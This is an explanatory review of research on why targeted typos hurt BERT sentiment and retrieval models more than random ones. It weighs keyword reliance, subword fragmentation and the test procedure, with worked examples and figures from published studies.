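The ratios are close to the 1.3 and 1.5 from Sun's SQuAD figures, even though this experiment did not search for typos or use gradients. This is good evidence that in short questions a typo in an important word does more harm than one in a random word, but not several times more.

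Most of the extra harm came from keeping typos out of stopwords. On Natural Questions, the score fell from 49.5% to 40.6% when Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas did this, and slightly further, to 38.9%, when they put typos only in the shared phrases. An importance score that only recognised stopwords would therefore have captured most of the effect.

Each eligible word had a 20% chance of a typo, so about half of the queries with three eligible words should have had none. Yet the MS MARCO score dropped by 63% in the shared-phrase setting, which would hardly be possible if so many queries were unchanged. The software probably put at least one typo in every query. If so, the test was close to Sun's limit of one typo, at least for the short MS MARCO queries.

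Rarity is another possible cause of the difference. The retriever did worse when the misspelled word was rarer in its training questions, and names vary more from one set of questions to another than words like *who* and *was*. A typo in a name may therefore do harm partly because the retriever had little training on the name to begin with. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas didn't separate the two effects.

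Later studies often exclude unimportant words from the typos. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) describes tests that put typos in 10% and 25% of the words in each query, but never in words on a stopword list. Zhuang and Zuccon had likewise skipped words of three letters or fewer. The "random" words in such tests are already fairly informative, so the results lie somewhere between those of Sun's random and targeted settings.

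Errors in names also stand out when nobody chooses where the errors fall. In *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness*, Bao (2026) converted questions to synthetic speech in four English accents, transcribed them with a speech recogniser, and passed the transcripts to systems that retrieve documents before a large language model answers. On one set of questions that require combining several documents, a damaged name was present in 87–96% of the cases where a right answer turned wrong. On two other sets, the share was 54–82%. Because these percentages cover only the failures, they partly reflect how often speech recognisers garble names, as well as how much harm a garbled name does.

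## The view that a few words decide the verdict

The simplest explanation of the gap is that a sentiment classifier relies on a few words, so a typo in one of them removes much of the information it uses, while a typo elsewhere removes almost none. Sun and colleagues interpreted their results this way, writing that BERT has "unbalanced attention" to typos and that "only the adversarial attacks based on informative parts really matter". They were describing effects on accuracy and did not examine the attention weights.

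Jin and colleagues had come to a similar view while building an attack that replaces words with synonyms. They observed that "only some keywords act as influential signals" for the model, so they designed the attack to find those keywords first. To check that choosing words this way mattered, they ran the attack again on randomly chosen words, replacing the same share of each text.

| Task | Words replaced (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Most important words replaced | Random words replaced |
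|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (one sentence each) | 16.7 | 86.0 | 11.5 | 68.3 |
| News topics | 22.0 | 94.2 | 12.5 | 80.8 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 18.5 | 89.4 | 4.0 | 59.2 |

*BERT's accuracy before and after the synonym attack of Jin and colleagues.*

Choosing the important words to replace multiplied the loss by 4.2 on film reviews, not far from the factor of 3.5 for a single typo in Sun's experiment. The replacements were correctly spelled words with similar meanings, so misspelling can't explain the gap, which probably makes this the best evidence for the keyword view.

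### A scorer that adds up words

A toy classifier shows how reliance on keywords produces the gap. Suppose it gives *thrilling* +2.4, *slow* −0.9 and every other word 0, and adds up the numbers. The sentence "a slow film with a truly thrilling ending" gets a score $s$ of 1.5. The logistic function turns that into a probability that the review is positive:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.5}} \approx 0.82.$$

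If a typo makes a word unrecognisable, its number drops out of the sum:

| Misspelled word | Score | Probability of positive | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.82 | Positive |
| *thrilling* | −0.9 | 0.29 | Negative |
| *slow* | 2.4 | 0.92 | Positive |
| Any of the other six | 1.5 | 0.82 | Positive |

In this toy example, a targeted typo always flips the label, and a random typo does so one time in eight. On a test set made up of such sentences, targeted typos would reduce accuracy from 100% to 0%, and random ones would reduce it to 87.5%. Removal scores would identify the right word to target. By the formula of Jin and colleagues, *thrilling* scores 0.53 + 0.53 = 1.06, *slow* scores −0.10, and the other words score 0. The example has no subword pieces and no typo search, so neither is necessary for an accuracy gap between targeted and random typos.

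Real classifiers of this kind do fairly well. In *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015), a logistic regression that used only which words a sentence contained labelled 81.1% of SST-2 sentences correctly, compared with 92.9% for Sun's BERT. A model can therefore get most of the labels right while ignoring how the words fit together.

The words have to be the right ones, and people tend to think of only some of them. For the early study *Thumbs up?*, two graduate students each listed words they expected to indicate a good or bad film review. A program that counted the words on one of these lists classified only 58% of the reviews correctly, and a better-chosen list reached 69%.

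### What survives shuffling

BERT recomputes each word's vector from its context, so it could in principle behave nothing like the toy model. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Out of Order* by shuffling the words of each sentence. They fine-tuned BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT. For each model, they kept the SST-2 development sentences that it labelled correctly and balanced the two labels, so shuffling would reduce the accuracy of a model that depended entirely on word order from 100% to about 50%.

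After a random shuffle of the words, the models still labeled 84.0% of the sentences correctly, averaged over ten shuffles and the three models. When the researchers shuffled the words in blocks of three, the models labeled 90.6% correctly. Their average confidence fell only from 0.99 to 0.96. On a task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, the same shuffling lowered accuracy to 50.7%, so the models could use word order when the task required it.

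Pham and colleagues also made a RoBERTa classifier more sensitive to word order by first training it to spot sentences in which two words were swapped. When the words were shuffled, it then kept only 77.0% of its correct sentiment labels, down from 84.3%. The extra training didn't improve its accuracy on normal sentences, which averaged 94.2% compared with 94.5% before, though it helped slightly on the other five tasks they tried. Word order evidently adds little to predicting SST-2 labels from the words alone.

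This does not yet show that a *few* words decide the verdict. A shuffled sentence keeps all its original words, so a classifier that combined weak hints from all of them would handle shuffled sentences just as well. Pham and colleagues therefore looked for the most important word in each sentence. They scored the words with LIME, the method based on random deletions, and looked up the highest-scoring word in the Opinion Lexicon, a dictionary of 2,006 positive and 4,783 negative words.

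The sentence was positive in all 174 cases where the top word was in the positive list, and negative in 119 of the 126 cases where it was in the negative list. Pham and colleagues concluded that a single word is enough to predict the label of at least 60% of the development sentences.

The 60% figure is an extrapolation, because it assumes that top words missing from the dictionary would have behaved like the listed ones. The word analysis covered only the 523 of 804 sentences that RoBERTa labelled correctly in all five random shuffles. Context matters least in these sentences, so a single strong word is most likely to decide the label there. In 223 of the 523, the top word wasn't in the dictionary. The top word matched the label in 174 + 119 = 293 sentences, which is 56% of those analysed and 36% of the 804. A larger dictionary, SentiWords, covered 413 of the top words, and 367 of them matched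 the label, or 46% of the 804.

The method is also slightly circular. LIME measures how much a word supports the label that the model predicted, and the model was right about every sentence in the set. The top word therefore best supports the correct answer, and finding it requires running the classifier first. The matches show that the words that most support the classifier's prediction have ordinary meanings that agree with the label, like *thrilling* in a positive review. They are weaker evidence that such a word would be enough on its own.

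### How many words count

Sun's accuracy figures allow a direct test of the most extreme version of the view, in which only one word per sentence matters. One typo in the most informative word cost 23.9 points, and one in the least informative word cost 1.2. Suppose that every word except the top one is as harmless as the least informative word. In a sentence of 20 words, a random typo hits the top word one time in 20, so it should cost

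$$\frac{1}{20} \times 23.9 + \frac{19}{20} \times 1.2 \approx 2.3 \text{ points}.$$

The actual loss was 6.8 points, about three times as much. A typo in one of the other 19 words must therefore have caused an average loss of 5.9 points, nearly five times the loss from one in the least informative word. The total would fit a case where about five of the 20 words were as sensitive as the top one and typos in the other 15 were nearly harmless, though sensitivity probably falls gradually down the ranking.

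Sentence length affects this calculation, because a random typo is more likely to hit the most informative word in a short sentence. But if that were the only sensitive word, random typos would have to hit it about one time in four to reach 6.8 points, as if the typical sentence were four words long.

The other objection is that the gradient norm may have picked the wrong word, in which case a typo in the real deciding word would lower accuracy by more than 23.9 points. The exhaustive attack in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* gives a rough idea of how much more, since one edit lowered the accuracy of a different BERT sentiment classifier by 44.5 points. Replacing 23.9 with 44.5 raises the expected loss from a random typo to 3.4 points, still only half of what Sun and colleagues measured.

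So the one-word version is wrong for this classifier, and a version with several words fits much better. However, these figures are averages over 872 sentences and could hide differences between reviews. Some may depend on a single word, while others may be so evenly balanced that a typo almost anywhere changes the verdict. The calculation also doesn't show why a typo does damage. A typo in *film* can't change anything in the toy model, where *film* has no weight, but it can do harm in BERT by putting something new and misleading in the word's place.

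### Evidence or shortcut

Sun and colleagues treat sensitivity to informative words as a weakness. One objection is that a sentiment classifier should depend on *thrilling*, because the reviewer used that word to express an opinion. A classifier that gave the same answer without the word would be ignoring the best evidence in the sentence.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, distinguishes legitimate evidence from shortcuts using the sentence "the pizza was amazing". If most reviewers in the data like pizza, both *pizza* and *amazing* correlate with positive labels. Replacing *pizza* with *movie* leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing *amazing* with *greasy* reverses it. A model that has learned to treat *pizza* as positive will fail on reviews by people who dislike pizza, but it is much harder to imagine reviewers who use *amazing* as an insult. By this test,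 *thrilling* is legitimate evidence, as *amazing* is.

People seem to find the distinction easy to apply. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020), two annotators sorted words that correlated strongly with labels into genuine and spurious ones and agreed on about 96% of them.

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the stricter position that no single word in a test of language understanding should give any information about the label, because negation, metaphor or sarcasm can reverse its effect. They accept that using the word *amazing* is a good way to classify film reviews, but they call it a "red herring" for anyone who wants to know whether a machine understands how people express feelings.

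The disagreement is mostly about purpose. Sun and colleagues asked whether a classifier copes with ordinary typing errors, and Eisenstein's test seems more useful for that practical question. Gardner and colleagues have a point about claims concerning what BERT understands, since the shuffling results show how little understanding SST-2 requires.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested directly whether BERT uses sentiment words as shortcuts. They used a language model to propose surface patterns, such as whether a text contains *best*, *terrific* or *perfect*, and kept those that correlated with a label. Another language model then rewrote texts to remove the pattern but keep the meaning. If BERT's prediction changed, it had been relying on the pattern itself.

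Ravuru and Srivastava could test five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB, a collection of longer film reviews, and none had a significant effect. The average change in BERT's probability was 0.3 percentage points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDB. The same method did find shortcuts in a task where BERT judges whether one sentence follows from another. Rewriting the sentences to share fewer words lowered the probability of "follows" by up to 15 points. Ravuru and Srivastava explain the contrast by noting that sentiment words express the label, whereas the number of shared words has no logical connection with whether one sentence follows from another. They ran the sentiment test on a single training run of one model, so the evidence is fairly limited.

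This result is compatible with heavy damage from targeted typos. A rewrite that removes *terrific* substitutes another approving expression that BERT can still use, whereas a typo leaves nothing useful in the word's place.

The results of the synonym attack are harder to reconcile with the idea that BERT follows meaning. Jin and colleagues had human judges label the film reviews after the attack, and the judges agreed with the original labels 92% of the time. Yet changing "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully" flipped an older network's label for one review from negative to positive. The results probably differ because the attack tried up to 50 synonyms per word and kept the ones that did harm, while Ravuru and Srivastava made ordinary rewrites. BERT seems to handle typical rewordings but fail on carefully selected ones.

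*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025), by contrast, studies a real shortcut, planted in film reviews by making one actor's name appear only in positive training reviews and another's only in negative ones. GPT-2, an early generative language model, learned the connection even though the names were in only 0.3% of the reviews. When the researchers put a name into test reviews of the opposite sentiment, accuracy on them fell by 33 points on average. With names in 1% of the training reviews, the model got all such reviews wrong. The researchers traced much of the effect to a few attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) in the later layers. These heads reacted to the name and pushed the output towards a label regardless of the rest of the review.

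Typos could help tell the two cases apart. Misspelling an actor's name should raise accuracy on reviews where the name misleads the model, whereas misspelling *thrilling* only removes information the model needs. Sun's procedure couldn't reveal such an improvement, because it counted a sentence as a failure if BERT mislabeled any version of it. The size of the gap therefore doesn't indicate whether BERT's informative words were evidence or shortcuts. The argument that they were mostly evidence rests on the other studies.

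### Negation and longer reviews

The word *not* fits neither category neatly. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe such words with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the word were replaced with a different one. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text with another label would change that label to the one in question. A director's name is low on both, so a good model should ignore it. *Not* is often necessary but almost never sufficient, so a good model has to use it together with the words around it.

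The two probabilities also clarify what a typo experiment can measure. A targeted typo that flips the label shows that the model needed the word, but not that the word would have been enough without the others. Taken literally, "a few words decide the verdict" suggests that those words are enough. The evidence for that comes mainly from the 81% accuracy of word counts and, with the limits already described, from the top-word analysis.

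Negation should narrow the gap between targeted and random typos. The toy scorer wrongly gives "the film is not thrilling" a positive score of +2.4. A classifier that handles negation gets the sentence right, but it needs both *not* and *thrilling*. Losing *not* turns the sentence into praise, and losing *thrilling* leaves almost nothing to judge by. A random typo has a 40% chance of hitting one of these two words, compared with a 12.5% chance of hitting the single deciding word in the earlier example. Sun and colleagues didn't report results for negated sentences separately, so the narrower gap is a prediction.

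Many other tests would miss the effect because they avoid short or common words. The attack by Jin and colleagues skips stopwords, such as *none*. Zhuang and Zuccon added typos to search queries but skipped words of three letters or fewer, which excludes *not*.

Longer reviews should shift the gap between targeted and random typos to larger typo budgets (K). Suppose a 20-word review contains *thrilling* and *gripping*, each worth +2.4, and *slow*, worth −0.9, for a score of 3.9. One typo can lower the score only to 1.5, so the label survives wherever the typo falls. Two targeted typos flip the label, but two typos in randomly chosen different words flip it only if they hit that pair, a 1-in-190 chance. The repeated evidence thus removes the gap at K = 1 and makes it very large at K = 2. In Sun's experiment, the first targeted typo already flipped about a quarter of the correct labels, so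 many SST sentences evidently lacked a second strong word to preserve the label.

The evidence from real long reviews only partly supports this. On the one-sentence reviews, the synonym attack had to change 16.7% of the words, or about three per review, to reduce BERT's accuracy to about 12%. On IMDB, where reviews average 215 words, it reached a similar accuracy by changing 6.1% of the words, or about 13 per review. The attack needed more changes when there was more evidence, but the number of changes grew much more slowly than the length of the review.

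*Evaluating Text Classification Robustness to Part-of-Speech Adversarial Examples* (2024) describes an attack on nouns, verbs and adjectives. Changing 15% of the words cut accuracy by 84.5% on Yelp business reviews but by only 44.4% on IMDB, and the paper suggests this may be because IMDB reviews are longer and more detailed. Jin and colleagues' attack, however, had to change more words in a Yelp review (about 21) than in an IMDB review, although the Yelp reviews were shorter. Length is apparently a poor guide to how much independent evidence a review contains.

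Some texts express a feeling without any keywords, and the toy scorer gives them zero. Newer language models can detect emotion in such texts. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) used short clinical descriptions that contained no words from lists covering six emotions and at most one generally positive or negative word. Probes, which are small classifiers applied to a model's internal state, still scored 0.93 to 0.99 at detecting emotion in them, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If reliance on keywords causes the gap between targeted and random typos, that gap should be small in texts like these.

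## The view that typos break words into misleading pieces

If a classifier relies on a few words, a typo in *inspire* should do more harm than one in *the*, but that doesn't explain why one wrong letter is enough to make BERT fail to recognize the word. Sun and colleagues suggested that part of the reason is the tokenizer, which splits a misspelled word into different pieces from the correct one. *Noisy Text Data* goes further and gives the tokenizer's handling of misspelled words as the reason for BERT's drop in performance.

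### How one letter changes every piece

WordPiece has no entry for *inspird*, so it repeatedly takes the longest match from the left, and BERT receives [ins, ##pi, ##rd].

The examples in *Noisy Text Data* follow the same pattern. BERT's vocabulary contains each of these words whole when the spelling is correct:

| Correct word | Misspelling | Pieces of the misspelling |
|---|---|---|
| nature | natuee | nat, ##ue, ##e |
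| rather | rathee | rat, ##hee |
| driving | drivibg | dr, ##ib, ##g |

Splitting a word does no harm in itself. The tokenizer splits the correctly spelled *communicates* into *communicate* and ##s, and their embeddings together approximate the word fairly well. It splits *natuee*, a misspelling of *nature*, into *nat*, ##ue and ##e. On its own, *nat* means someone who wants political independence for a country, and ##ue and ##e occur in a great many unrelated words. BERT learned each piece's embedding from the words that usually contain it, so these three embeddings give no indication that the word is *nature*.

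BERT's layers can learn that a particular sequence of pieces has its own meaning, rather than simply adding up the embeddings. They have to do this for ordinary rare words such as *paracetamol*, which the tokenizer cuts into *para*, *ce*, *tam* and *ol*. But *paracetamol* produces the same four pieces every time, so BERT can learn the combination from repeated examples, while a particular typo may never have occurred in its training text.

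Typos usually fragment words in this way. Ma, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *CharBERT*, deleted one random letter from each noun in a collection of news text, and about 78% of the nouns then split into completely different pieces. For example, *backhand* originally split into *back* and *hand*, but without the *k* it split into *b*, *ach* and *and*.

Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Can Pretrained Language Models Derive Correct Semantics from Corrupt Subwords under Noise?*, measured how much of a word's meaning survives a typo. They took adjectives from a sentiment dictionary and made one neighbouring-key error or swap in each, leaving the first and last letters alone. They compared BERT's output vectors for the correct and misspelled words by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They also had a sentiment classifier fine-tuned on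 SST-2 label misspelled versions of words it had labelled correctly.

| Effect of the typo on the word's pieces | Share of typos (%) | Similarity to the correct word | Sentiment still right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word was one piece, which is gone | 36 | 0.34 | 59 |
| Word was several pieces, all gone | 14 | 0.41 | 66 |
| Word was several pieces, some remain | 49 | 0.58 | 79 |

*Results for BERT. The shares don't add up to 100 because of rounding.*

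For comparison, the average similarity between a correct adjective and the word *the* was 0.69. A misspelled adjective was less similar to its correct form than *the* was, even when the typo left some of its pieces intact.

The sentiment results are not as bad. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so 59% accuracy means the classifier got a little information from the pieces, and 79% means it got quite a lot. If the pieces had misled it, for example by making positive words look negative, accuracy would have been below 50%. Typos in this test mostly removed the word's sentiment and seldom reversed it. But the classifier was tested on each word alone. Stray pieces could do more harm in a sentence, where they can change how BERT represents the words around them.

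### Random typos at a fixed rate

*Noisy Text Data* came out of work on a WhatsApp chatbot for screening job applicants, whose messages contained many typos. It tests how BERT copes with typos that fall anywhere in a text, by replacing a fixed share of each text's characters, chosen at random, with characters from neighbouring keys. The tests cover two sentiment tasks, IMDB and SST-2, which are scored by F1. They also cover STS-B, in which a model rates how similar two sentences are on a scale from 0 to 5 and is scored by the correlation with human ratings.

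| Characters replaced (%) | IMDB | SST-2 | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 15 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.29 |

These rates are higher than they look because they are per character, not per word. An SST-2 sentence has about 19 words, or roughly 100 characters, so a 10% rate means about ten typos, or one for every two words. At the same rate, an average IMDB review would contain more than a hundred typos.

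The SST-2 losses agree quite well with those of Tang and colleagues, who also made typos without searching for harmful ones. About ten typos lowered F1 by 19 points in *Noisy Text Data*, and about eight lowered accuracy by 18.8 points in Tang's test. The agreement is a little surprising because *Noisy Text Data* added the typos before splitting the data into training and test sets, so its BERT had seen equally damaged text during fine-tuning, while Tang's had not.

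The IMDB score fell faster than the SST-2 score, although a long review usually has more evidence left after some of its words are misspelled. Fragmentation may be part of the reason. BERT accepts at most 512 pieces, and a review with a hundred fragmented words has many more pieces than a clean one, so the end of a long review may have been cut off. The paper doesn't say how it handled long reviews.

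*Noisy Text Data* claims that random typos are damaging enough, but it took ten of them to do about as much damage as the single targeted typo in Sun's experiment (23.9 points). Part of that difference comes from Sun's typo search. Even so, the comparison supports the view that where a typo falls matters, though *Noisy Text Data* did not test targeted typos.

Its typos also affected longer words, which are more likely to carry an opinion, more often than short words like *the* and *it*. At a 10% rate per character, a three-letter word stays intact 73% of the time (0.9³) and a ten-letter word only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

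### Changing the tokenizer

If WordPiece is to blame, another tokenizer should do better. *Noisy Text Data* compared WordPiece on STS-B with a tokenizer that keeps words whole and one that cuts them into sequences of up to six letters. Both did worse than WordPiece. The whole-word tokenizer scored 0.69 on clean text and 0.41 with 10% of the characters replaced, the letter-sequence tokenizer scored 0.73 and 0.46, and WordPiece scored 0.89 and 0.65.

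This is weak evidence about tokenizers in general, because the researchers didn't pre-train BERT again. They gave the new tokenizers' output to a model that only had embeddings for WordPiece's vocabulary, so anything outside that vocabulary, including many correctly spelled words, became the unknown token. The losses from typos were also about the same for all three tokenizers at the 10% rate (0.24 to 0.28). The paper's argument against WordPiece therefore depends on its worked examples.

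A fairer test trains a separate model for each tokenizer. *RETVec* (2023) did this with classifiers that sorted news stories by topic. Models that split text only at spaces resisted typos better than models that used BPE or SentencePiece, two common ways of cutting words into pieces. A whole-word model usually loses a misspelled word entirely, so if the pieces were merely uninformative, a model that received them should have done at least as well. This is perhaps the best evidence that the pieces mislead a model.

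Sun and colleagues made a similar comparison on SST. They trained two older recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word. One used GloVe, a table of ready-made vectors for whole words, and the other added vectors for short sequences of letters. They then tested both networks on the sentences they had misspelled to fool BERT.

| Typo budget K | GloVe | GloVe with letter sequences | BERT |
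|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.4 | 85.7 | 92.9 |
| 1 | 79.0 | 79.8 | 70.3 |
| 2 | 77.2 | 77.5 | 62.3 |
| 5 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 53.6 |

*Accuracy in % on sentences with targeted typos chosen against BERT.*

One typo lowered the GloVe network's score by 6.4 points and BERT's by 22.6, leaving the older, weaker model well ahead. The tokenizer may not explain the whole difference, because the test measures how well an attack on BERT transfers to the GloVe network. The GloVe network may have relied on a different word from BERT. It would also treat most misspellings of a word alike, as an unknown word, so searching for a harmful typo would have helped the attack little. Sun and colleagues would have had to run the same attack directly on the GloVe network to separate the tokenizer's effect from these other factors.

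They also concluded from this table that letter information makes a model more robust. The network with letter sequences lost 5.9 points at K = 1, half a point less than the network without them, a difference of about four sentences out of 872.

### Models that read letters

Later studies gave BERT better access to spelling. *CharacterBERT* (El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues, 2020) removed word pieces altogether. The model looks up a short vector for each letter, passes these vectors through filters that respond to sequences of one to seven letters, and combines the results into a single embedding for the whole word. The rest of the network is the same as BERT's, and the researchers pre-trained an ordinary BERT under the same conditions for comparison.

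They tested both models on pairs of clinical sentences, where the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. On clean text, CharacterBERT led by less than 1 point of F1. When they misspelled each word of the test set with a probability of 40%, its lead grew to about 5 points. So splitting words into pieces does make typos more harmful, but CharacterBERT's scores fell as well.

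Typos also disturb models that read letters. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) points out that the filters in such models detect specific letter sequences, so a wrong letter can radically change the result. In CharacterBERT, 1,536 of the 2,048 filters cover six or seven letters, and every stretch of that length in *inspire* includes its middle letter. If that letter is wrong, only the narrower filters can still find sequences from the correct word.

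Ma and colleagues kept the word pieces and added a second channel that reads the text letter by letter. They also trained the model to restore misspelled words. They left out one part at a time to compare what each contributed. The task was to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and about 52% of the words in the misspelled version had a random typo.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy with typos (%) |
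|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.7 | 63.4 |
| With letter channel, not trained on typos | 91.4 | 68.3 |
| Trained on typos, no letter channel | 90.7 | 75.8 |
| With letter channel and trained on typos | 91.7 | 80.1 |

The letter channel alone recovered 4.9 of the 27.3 points that BERT lost, and training on typos alone recovered 12.4. A model that only receives pieces can evidently learn to cope with many misspellings if it sees enough of them. This makes the tokenizer look less like the root of the problem and more like something that makes typos harder to learn. (CharacterBERT and its BERT counterpart also improved after training on noisy text.)

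The full model's advantage over BERT was smaller in question answering. When only the questions had typos, BERT's F1 on SQuAD 2.0 fell by 26.2 points and the full model's fell by 22.3.

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) adds the embeddings of a token's first 16 bytes (in English, usually its first 16 letters) to the token's own embedding. The tokenizer stays the same, but the embeddings of *nat* and *nature* then share some spelling information.

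### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers

In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) ran the most controlled comparison of tokenizers. They trained fourteen language models of about a billion parameters each that differed only in their tokenizers, with the same architecture, the same mixture of training text and matching starting parameters. They then tested the models on clean and damaged versions of simple multiple-choice questions, such as "The capital of France is", in five languages.

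Altıntaş and colleagues report that tokenizers that keep words whole tend to be more vulnerable to noise, because one wrong character turns a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that words stored as one piece ended up furthest from their correct vectors. For example, ByT5's tokenizer reads single bytes, while multilingual BERT's keeps about 90% of English words whole. Averaged over several kinds of noise in all five languages, the ByT5 model lost 18% of its clean accuracy and the multilingual BERT model lost 24%.

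The English results are more mixed. With neighbouring-key errors, the ByT5 model lost 19% and the multilingual BERT model 24%, but with typos such as *doctro* for *doctor*, ByT5 lost 17% and multilingual BERT 11%. The English part of the benchmark has about 28 questions per type of damage, so each of these differences amounts to one or two questions. Altıntaş and colleagues also found no significant correlation between how finely a tokenizer splits words and how well its model did on the benchmark.

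One of their examples involves no fragmentation. They changed *week* to *weak* in "The number of days in a week is", and six of the fourteen models answered incorrectly, although both words are whole tokens. The typo caused these errors by turning the most important word in the question into a different real word.

### Why the place of the typo still matters

The main objection to blaming the tokenizer is that it can break almost any misspelled word into pieces. If that alone caused the harm, a typo in an unimportant word would hurt about as much as one in an important word. But in Sun's experiment, a typo in the least informative word lowered performance by only 1.2 points. One of those typos changed *it* to *ut* in "ut's a charming and often affecting journey", and the classifier's prediction stayed the same.

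Jin and colleagues' synonym attack, which uses no misspellings, also did far more harm when it replaced important words than when it replaced random ones, so the choice of word can matter even without fragmentation.

The natural reply is that the two effects multiply. How much a sentence depends on a word sets how much there is to lose, and fragmentation sets how much of it the typo destroys. The toy classifier that adds up word scores makes this precise. Suppose a typo hits a word with score $w$ in a sentence with total score $s$. Let $r$ be the share of the word's score that survives and $e$ the push, in either direction, from the new pieces. The new total is

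$$s' = s - (1 - r)\,w + e.$$

The example sentence "a slow film with a truly thrilling ending" has $s = 1.5$, and *thrilling* contributes $w = 2.4$. If the new pieces add nothing ($e = 0$), the label flips when $2.4(1 - r)$ exceeds 1.5, which happens when less than 37.5% of the word's score survives. If the tokenizer preserved half of the score, the label would not change. A typo in *film*, which has $w = 0$, flips the label only if $e$ is below −1.5.

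The last term, $e$, is the damage from misleading pieces, which doesn't depend on the word's importance. If it were large, typos would do a lot of harm in any word. Sun's 1.2-point loss suggests that it is small for the least informative words, even after a typo search. It may be larger for other words, and in short questions, where a typo in the least informative word did a lot of damage.

If the effects do multiply, better handling of spelling should shrink the losses from targeted and random typos by roughly the same proportion. The gap in points would narrow, but a targeted typo would still be several times as harmful as a random one. None of these experiments tests this prediction, because El Boukkouri, Ma and their colleagues placed typos at random, while Sun's GloVe comparison used only targeted ones. Running Sun's three settings on both CharacterBERT and its BERT counterpart would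 test it directly.

### Do informative words break more easily?

The tokenizer could still explain the gap by itself if typos fragmented informative words more than others. They might, because informative words tend to be longer and rarer than words like *the*, but the available figures suggest that typos fragment rare words less.

BERT stores common words as single pieces, and a typo always destroys a single piece. A rarer word already consists of several pieces, and some of them can survive. Ma and colleagues found that the tokenizer splits about 28% of correctly spelled nouns, which leaves 72% whole. A deleted letter gave 78% of all nouns completely different pieces. All of the whole nouns must be among them, so the other 6 points came from nouns that were already split:

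$$\frac{78 - 72}{28} \approx 21\%.$$

Only about a fifth of the split nouns lost every piece. The figure was nearly the same for the adjectives that Li and colleagues studied, where 14 of every 63 typos in split words (22%) left no piece intact. They found that large surviving pieces, such as *upset* from *upsetting*, preserved the meaning, while small fragments usually didn't.

In sentiment classification, fragmentation therefore probably doesn't affect informative words more than others. Common opinion words like *beautiful* are whole pieces, and so are *the* and *it*, so a typo destroys all of them equally. In question answering, the important words are more often names, which BERT tends to split. In the news text that Ma and colleagues used, split words made up 17.8% of all words but included 45.3% of the names. A typo in a name is therefore more likely to leave one of its pieces intact,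 but BERT handled split words less well even when they were spelled correctly.

Sun and colleagues didn't report how many pieces their chosen words had, so nobody can check this directly from their results. Their scoring method may have favoured split words anyway, because a word in four pieces has four chances to contain the most sensitive piece. Misspelling a word usually splits it into more pieces and so gives it more chances, which may be one reason the program kept choosing words it had already misspelled.

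## The view that the test procedure creates much of the gap

Accuracy in Sun's experiment depends on which word the test misspells, which misspelling it uses, and how many typos it allows. Only the choice of word concerns how much the classifier relies on particular words, so the test procedure could account for part of the gap between targeted and random typos.

Yoo and colleagues make a general version of this argument about attacks on language models. They point out that researchers often change the search method and the set of allowed edits at the same time, so nobody can tell which change raised the success rate. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) gives an example. Jin and colleagues' synonym attack had a higher success rate than an older attack based on a genetic algorithm, which combines and varies the most misleading texts over several rounds. Under the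 same constraints, the genetic algorithm did better, though it ran the model more than 40 times as often. Neither study discusses typos in Sun's experiment, so applying the argument to it is an inference.

### How far a typo search can widen the gap

Sun and colleagues searched for harmful misspellings in the targeted setting and probably in the random one too. Searching in both settings doesn't cancel out. Suppose that each misspelling of a word flips the label with probability $q$, independently of the others. After $m$ tries, the search has flipped a share

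$$1 - (1 - q)^m$$

of the sentences. One targeted typo flipped 25.7% of the sentences that BERT had labelled correctly, and one random typo flipped 7.3%. The comparison with Tang and colleagues' unsearched typos suggested that the search was worth roughly three independent tries. With $m = 3$, a single typo drawn blindly would flip

$$q_{\text{targeted}} = 1 - (1 - 0.257)^{1/3} \approx 9.4\%, \qquad q_{\text{random}} = 1 - (1 - 0.073)^{1/3} \approx 2.5\%.$$

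Those shares correspond to losses of 8.8 points for targeted typos and 2.3 points for random ones, so the gap would be 6.4 points instead of 17.1. On these assumptions, the search created nearly two thirds of the gap in points. It hardly changed the ratio. A targeted typo did 3.5 times as much damage as a random one with the search and would do 3.8 times as much without it.

The independence assumption could be badly wrong for informative words. In the toy classifier that adds up word scores, every misspelling of *thrilling* removes the word, so either all of them flip the label or none do. Searching among misspellings then makes no difference, and a blind targeted typo would cause the full 23.9-point drop. A blind random typo caused a 2.4-point drop in Tang's test, so the gap would be 21.5 points, larger than the one Sun and colleagues measured. The effect of the search therefore depends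 on whether different misspellings of an informative word do similar damage, but Sun and colleagues report only searched typos.

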